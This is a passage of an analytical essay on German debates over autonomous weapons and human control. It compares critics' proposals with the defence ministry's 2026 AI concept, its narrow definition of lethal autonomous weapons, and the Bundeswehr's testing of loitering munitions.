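All these critics except Altmann asked Germany to write down how much the Bundeswehr may leave to machines, which it could do without waiting for other countries. In 2019 Sauer called for a guideline for the whole Bundeswehr that would settle, for each step of an attack, what people must decide and what machines may do. He suggested a five-level scale like the one for self-driving cars. Germany could then present its guideline in Geneva as a model. By 2023 he thought a UN agreement was so unlikely that Germany should regulate itself first and campaign abroad afterwards.

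Germany still had no such document in 2022, when Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues proposed stricter rules for autonomous weapons in cities than for autonomous submarines. In cities, a person might have to monitor the weapon and intervene. They also wanted the document to state the military benefits of autonomy, such as speed and the protection of soldiers.

Dahlmann told parliament in May 2023 that Germany was already taking part in arms projects with autonomous functions, and that the government largely let the companies decide what role humans would play (*Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, Dahlmann 2023). Engineers who design a screen or choose training data also determine what a soldier will later be able to understand and stop. The United States has had a directive on the subject since 2012. Dahlmann also wanted a broad public debate in Germany, but not one that lasted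 ten years and was led mainly by the defence ministry, like the debate on armed drones.

Sauer argued in 2023 that a guideline would not put the Bundeswehr at a military disadvantage, because it would not use autonomous weapons against people anyway and could use all other systems against military targets as long as meaningful human control remained. This is convincing for air defence but less so for loitering munitions in a city, where Sauer wants a person to select and attack each target, because an enemy without that rule could sometimes strike first. Sauer's better argument is that soldiers need protection from their own weapons' mistakes, and that a clever enemy can fool image recognition cheaply.

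The peace groups wanted a guideline to prevent uncontrolled development, whereas Sauer also wanted one so that the Bundeswehr could use autonomy responsibly. That difference mattered little while there was no guideline. But when the defence ministry's new rules came, Sauer welcomed them in a July 2026 article, which his *List of Publications* lists as "Endlich!" ("Finally!").

### Non-compliance, verification and jamming

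The most common objection to all these proposals is that Russia or China would not comply. Sauer replies that states have occasionally broken other arms-control treaties, and that this is no reason to have no rules, because violations can be punished only if a rule exists. He adds that the leading military powers have their own interest in limits, because much of the technology comes from civilian companies and will spread quickly to their enemies.

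Neither reply helps a country whose enemy ignores the rules in the middle of a war. In Altmann's scenario, restraint by one side would still help, since its officers could recognise a false alarm and hold their fire, but that side might lose its fleet if the attack was real. Altmann accepts that his ban would require a major change of thinking in Washington and Moscow. Sauer's national guideline is the more practical proposal for Germany because it does not depend on such a change.

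Verification is harder still. Inspectors can count warheads, but they cannot see from the outside whether a drone waits for an order before it attacks. Sauer admitted in the interview that he did not know whether or how anyone could verify human control, and said that research had barely begun. In 2013 Altmann and Mark Gubrud, another member of ICRAC, proposed that armed forces should keep secure records of the data from remote-controlled attacks, so that a state could show afterwards that a person had given the order. Altmann mentions this proposal only in a footnote to his 2019 evidence. Such records might clear a state that had followed the rules, but they would not prove that its weapons had no hidden autonomous mode.

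The war in Ukraine has made the military objection more concrete. If the enemy jams the radio link, a remote-controlled drone is useless, but one that can find its own target may still hit it. Çetin and Menninger themselves describe Ukraine's Saker Scout drones, which can identify and attack military objects where communications are blocked and can navigate by landmarks when satellite signals fail.

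Sauer answers that autonomy creates weaknesses of its own. In 2011, for example, Iran apparently captured an American drone by feeding it false GPS data. Sauer is right about these weaknesses, but they do not make a jammed remote-controlled drone any more useful. Dahlmann's distinction between a target and a class of targets suggests a better answer. If an operator picks out a particular tank and the software only completes the attack after the link fails, a person has still chosen the target, and this would meet part of the military need.

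The objection remains strong where the operator cannot see a target before losing contact. It is strongest against Altmann's ban, which would prohibit any munition that searches for a tank by itself after contact is lost. The campaign could accept such a munition under strict rules. Sauer's position is less clear. He says that human control does not mean remote control, but in 2023 he also wrote that a person must be able to manage the weapon at any time, which is impossible once the link is lost.

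## Human control in the Bundeswehr's new rules and weapons purchases

In 2026 Germany introduced national rules of the kind Sauer and Dahlmann had called for. The defence ministry's AI concept, a regulation for the ministry and the Bundeswehr, came into force on 9 April. *AI guidelines* (Table.Briefings, 2026) reported on it in late May, and the ministry released a public version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (BMVg, 2026), in August. The ministry says this version is "largely" based on the classified one, so outsiders cannot tell what the ministry left out.

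Much of the document deals with training, data and administration. On the few pages about weapons, the ministry settles an old question in the dispute by deciding that a person does not have to approve every attack.

### Control without interaction

The ministry writes that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". It says people should take part in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires it. How much they must do depends on the situation, and may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

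Interaction here means a person acting during the attack, such as by confirming a target on a screen. Control also includes what people decide beforehand, such as where a weapon may search and for how long. The ministry therefore no longer generally requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack before it happens. It instead requires context-appropriate human judgement and control, a standard Germany committed to politically in the Paris Declaration of February 2025.

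Wiegold (2026), in *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme*, traces this standard to the UN expert talks and equates it with "meaningful human control". The two standards overlap, but the critics' includes the power to intervene, which the ministry does not list among its conditions.

The ministry distinguishes between the open sea and the city, much as Sauer does. But Sauer required at least that a person trigger every shell in the city, while the ministry only indicates that cities may need more interaction than the sea.

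The same chapter of the AI concept describes artificial intelligence as a supporting tool and not "an autonomous decision-maker". The Bundeswehr (2026) likewise says on its website that people should continue to make the important decisions. But software that picks one tank out of several is making a decision. The ministry can reconcile its statements only if it regards the choice of target type and area as the important decision and the choice of the individual target as a detail. Critics who argue from human dignity regard the choice of the individual target as the important decision.

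### The conditions for assured control

The ministry, which says it shares this view with France, considers human control assured if people, among other things:

- have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it;
- can assess and monitor its reliability, and have tested and certified it;
- can set and validate the rules for its use;
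- give it a precise mission, including the aim, target types, duration and area;
- carry out the legal review that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons;
- take responsibility for the decision to use it and for any violations of humanitarian law, and use it only within a responsible chain of command.

These rules set real limits, because a soldier who launches a munition without a time limit or without knowing how it behaves in snow would break them. The ministry also responds to Dahlmann's complaint that companies alone were deciding the role of humans. If outside firms make design decisions, the ministry must ensure that someone has checked the product against NATO's principles for responsible AI.

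Nearly all the conditions concern what people do before launch. None requires that an operator be able to call off an attack. The list is not exhaustive, and the ministry may demand this ability for a particular weapon, but its general standard does not include it.

Responsibility is also unresolved. When AfD members of parliament asked who would answer for an attack on civilians caused by a software error, the federal government replied on 1 April 2026 that it could assess this only case by case. Eight days later, the AI concept assigned responsibility to "people", without specifying whether that meant the operator, the commander or the officials who approved the software. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, argues more generally that the international standard of human control needs to be defined more precisely, and that Germany should therefore work hard for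 international rules.

### The footnote on LAWS

The ministry complains that the public often wrongly equates military AI with lethal autonomous weapons. In a footnote, it defines these weapons, in agreement with the Foreign Office, more narrowly than almost anyone else in the debate. By this definition, a weapon is a lethal autonomous weapon system only if

- its primary purpose is to use lethal force "solely against persons"; and
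- it perceives its surroundings and its own internal state, assesses the situation, decides, acts rationally, evaluates the result and learns from it, all "without any human influence and control".

Germany's 2018 working definition at the UN also required an ability to develop self-awareness, which made it easy to ridicule. The footnote drops that requirement but otherwise closely resembles the ministry's 2014 draft, and Altmann's objections to that draft still apply. The footnote's definition excludes machines that hunt tanks, because they do not target persons, and machines that hunt soldiers but do not learn.

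The footnote's learning requirement is also odd because it describes a weapon that the Bundeswehr could not use under its own testing rules. Under the AI concept, the Bundeswehr must validate an AI system again whenever retraining has changed it, and a weapon that kept learning by itself in combat could hardly meet this rule. A ban on such weapons would therefore not limit Germany's options.

The footnote is also narrower than the government's other definitions. The 2021 Franco-German definition of fully autonomous weapons covered those that attack vehicles as well as people, and in its April reply to the AfD the government made no exception for weapons that attack vehicles. The footnote is out of date if German diplomats mean these broader definitions, but if they negotiate on the basis of the footnote, the ban they support would prohibit almost nothing.

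### Classifying a loitering munition

Suppose a Bundeswehr unit launches a loitering munition to search a five-by-five-kilometre area for battle tanks for thirty minutes. The munition searches the ground with a camera and image-recognition software. When the software detects a tank, the munition dives on it without human approval.

This is an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross's usage, since nobody intervenes after launch. It does not count as one under the ministry's footnote, because it targets vehicles, does not learn, and flies within limits that a person has set. The campaign's proposals would subject it to binding rules but not ban it. The unit could meet every condition for human control under the AI concept. It has specified the target type, duration and area, so control counts as assured if the soldiers also know their weapon and the ministry has reviewed it.

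If the munition targeted only soldiers instead of tanks, the Red Cross classification would stay the same, and so, surprisingly, would the ministry's. Somebody would still have set the munition's limits, and it still would not learn. The campaign would ban it. The ministry's conditions require the unit to specify target types but do not exclude people, although in 2018 the government had rejected letting machines decide to use force "against persons".

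If an operator looks at the picture and confirms each tank before the munition dives, it is not autonomous under any of the definitions. The Bundeswehr has operated its loitering munitions this way so far.

| Weapon and task | Red Cross usage | Ministry's footnote | Campaign's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition finds and attacks a tank by itself | Autonomous | Not a lethal autonomous weapon | Binding rules |
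| Munition finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Autonomous | Not a lethal autonomous weapon | Ban |
| Operator confirms each target | Not autonomous | Not a lethal autonomous weapon | No ban |
| Ship's defences fire after the crew releases them | Autonomous | Not a lethal autonomous weapon | Binding rules |
| Suppressive fire to rescue soldiers | Autonomous if the machine picks the positions | Not a lethal autonomous weapon | Ban if it targets people |

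### What the ministry told CORRECTIV

The last two cases in the table come from the ministry. In *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, Eckert (2026) asked the ministry when a weapon might act without human interaction. A spokeswoman replied that the decision to use military force remained with humans, but that the role of "partially autonomous functions" depended on the individual case.

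Her first example was a ship whose defences fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves once a person has released them. Most critics accept this for missiles and drones. Attack boats may have people on board, but Sauer would allow automatic defence against them too when a frigate is under massive attack.

The second example goes further. The ministry said a weapon could help rescue isolated soldiers by directing suppressive fire at enemy positions without further human interaction. Suppressive fire is meant to make enemy soldiers take cover, so it is directed at places where there are people. If an officer marks the positions on a map and the machine only aims and fires, a human has chosen the target, and the case is fairly unproblematic. If the machine locates the enemy itself, for instance from muzzle flashes, it performs both critical functions against people on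 land, where a wounded or surrendering soldier may be among them. The ministry did not specify in its answer which case it meant.

Eckert also asked which steps of an attack a human must always decide, and the spokeswoman said she could not generalise about what human control meant in practice. Sauer had asked in 2019 for a guideline that settled this question step by step.

According to Eckert, Germany also argued in Geneva that permanent direct control by a person was unnecessary. He sees a shift from 2020, when the government told the Left Party's members of parliament that a human must decide, control and take responsibility for "the use as such with its limits and conditions". The shift is smaller than it looks, because the 2020 answer was about the use of a weapon as a whole and did not promise that a person would approve every shot. The government now says explicitly what its earlier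 wording already allowed, and the sentence about lethal force remaining a human decision is almost unchanged.

### Buying and testing loitering munitions

The Bundeswehr was meanwhile acquiring weapons to which these rules apply. In *Krieg, KI und Kontrollverlust* (2025), Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an antimilitarist research group in Tübingen, complains that after a decade of argument over armed drones, German politicians suddenly decided to buy loitering munitions on a large scale and kept the makers and models secret. He dates the decision to early April 2025, during the coalition talks between the CDU, CSU and SPD. He thought it fairly clear even then that two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark, were among the suppliers.

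The secrecy did not last. On 4 May 2026, Defence Minister Boris Pistorius posed in front of Stark's loitering munition at an army demonstration. In November, the Bundeswehr began testing how troops would use such drones in combat. On 22 November, soldiers from its tank brigade in Lithuania prepared Helsing's HX-2 for launch during the exercise Freedom Shield II.

According to Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, the software largely finds and assigns targets by itself. A human supervises these steps but often only confirms what the software proposes. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone can fly the final approach on its own.

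On paper, a human is in the loop until the link fails. How much control this gives the operator depends on what he can see and how long he has to look. He can quickly check a clear picture of a tank in an open field, but if the screen shows a blurred shape labelled "tank", he is mostly trusting the software.

The government had already defended such weapons as essential to deterrence in its April reply to the AfD. Asked what it had learned from the long argument over armed drones, it answered that the armed forces needed AI-supported weapons to defend the country in future. It also said that the Bundeswehr considers the risks of not using AI, as well as those of using it, in its risk management. That is reasonable, since a unit without such weapons may lose soldiers to an enemy that has them. The government said less about its suppliers. It said that it influenced the training of their software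 through contracts, but when the AfD asked whether Helsing or Rheinmetall had to disclose their source code, it replied only that contracts for key technologies addressed such matters.

### The Bundestag study and the lost radio link

On 24 November 2026 German media reported on an internal study that supposedly raised doubts about the new drones. The study was the Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a 23-page paper that parliament's research service had finished on 6 November for a member of parliament. The member wanted to know when a person's involvement amounts to effective and legally sufficient control.

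The researchers, who did not examine the Bundeswehr's drones in particular, start from a definition close to the Red Cross's and conclude that autonomous functions are not illegal as such. Armies must achieve a lawful result, but international law does not prescribe which decisions a human must take. How much human intervention is required depends mainly on what the particular weapon can do. These conclusions support the ministry's refusal to demand interaction in every case and weaken the argument that weapons without human approval are already illegal.

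The researchers do, however, list monitoring and effective intervention among the criteria for human control, and at the end they turn to weapons that have lost their radio link. In their view, control does not automatically end when nobody can intervene any more. As Wiegold quotes them, they report demands for tight limits in such cases:

- the weapon must attack a specific target that people identified beforehand, and must not work from a "generalised" target profile;
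- the radius and the time in which it acts alone must be extremely small;
- it must switch itself off or return safely when the time runs out or it leaves the area;
- its behaviour must remain predictable if a sensor fails.

Sauer took this passage to mean that loitering munitions raise no problem of control if soldiers use them correctly, as he told Wiegold, his podcast co-host. Wiegold agrees that the study makes the drones look comparatively harmless in law, and says the other reports wrongly suggest the opposite.

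They are right about the drones as the Bundeswehr uses them now, because an operator confirms the target before the link breaks. But if the same drone loses contact while it is still searching, and then attacks the first object that looks like a tank, it works from a generalised profile. That would violate the first demand, even though the unit could still satisfy the ministry's conditions, which mention target types and not individual targets. Their conclusion therefore depends on how the Bundeswehr programs the drone to behave when it loses contact before anyone has confirmed a target.

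Sauer's 2023 essay left unclear whether a weapon can remain under human control after its link is lost. He now seems satisfied if people have set narrow enough limits before the connection fails.

### Sauer and Vohs against Marischka

Sauer and Vanessa Vohs, a co-author of the 2022 SWP paper on autonomous weapons, welcomed the ministry's rules before it published them. Their July 2026 article in the journal *Internationale Politik* was entitled "Bye bye, human in the loop: (Endlich) neue Regeln für Waffenautonomie", or "(Finally) new rules for weapon autonomy". They had been waiting for such rules since 2022, when they called for a national directive. Sauer had never taken human control to mean that somebody must press a button each time.

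Marischka takes the opposite view. In 2025 he wrote that it was unclear whether the Bundeswehr had already crossed the threshold to lethal autonomous weapons, and he doubted that anyone would notice when it did. Manufacturers can make a stored drone more autonomous with a software update. The start-ups say they are increasing production to thousands or even tens of thousands of drones a month, and Marischka concludes that nobody can plan to steer or seriously monitor so many individually. He also argues that in a war, any rule seems to help the enemy.

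The best reply to the point about updates is in the AI concept itself, which requires the Bundeswehr to validate a system again after changes, using qualified staff who did not help develop it. After substantial changes, the Bundeswehr must also repeat the check for compliance with laws and ethical standards. Critics had much less to cite before April, but if a manufacturer quietly added an autonomous mode now, it would be breaking a rule they could point to.

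Marischka's side can answer that the ministry is writing the rules, buying the weapons and judging its own compliance. The ministry also wants to update weapons at a "relatively high frequency", even during missions, which will put pressure on the people who test them. In the chapter on ethics, it says that the Bundeswehr must take account of how moral preferences change during crises and conflicts. This may be a harmless observation, but it is close to what Marischka fears.

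His example of Israel's Lavender software supports Sauer and Vohs's argument more than his own. Officers reportedly spent twenty to sixty seconds on each proposed target, mostly to confirm that the person was male, so having a human in the loop made little difference. If approval under time pressure is such a weak safeguard, it makes sense to put more effort into limiting targets, areas and times, and less into requiring final approval.

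Sauer's example of Stanislav Petrov, however, supports Marischka's case, because the system needed a person's judgement at the decisive moment. In 2023 Sauer himself warned of a "flash war" if humans no longer slowed the pace of battle. The ministry's conditions apply to one weapon and one mission at a time. They barely address the case that worries both Marischka and Altmann, in which thousands of drones face a Russian counterpart across the border. They also set no limit on how many drones a single soldier may supervise.

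Sauer and Vohs make the stronger case on whether the rules are an improvement, since the Bundeswehr would have bought the drones even without them. Marischka is more convincing on whether the rules will hold, at least until the ministry names a situation in which a person must approve the attack.

Some Social Democrats, whose party is in government, are also dissatisfied. In *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, a commentary for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a peace-policy circle around the SPD, Fersen (2026) accuses Germany of keeping the door open to lethal autonomous weapons. The circle wants humans alone to control every step in the use of military force, which would rule out even the ship's defences. In December the SPD member of parliament Ralf Stegner made a more modest demand. Referring to the AI concept, he called for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's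 use of autonomous weapons (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026).
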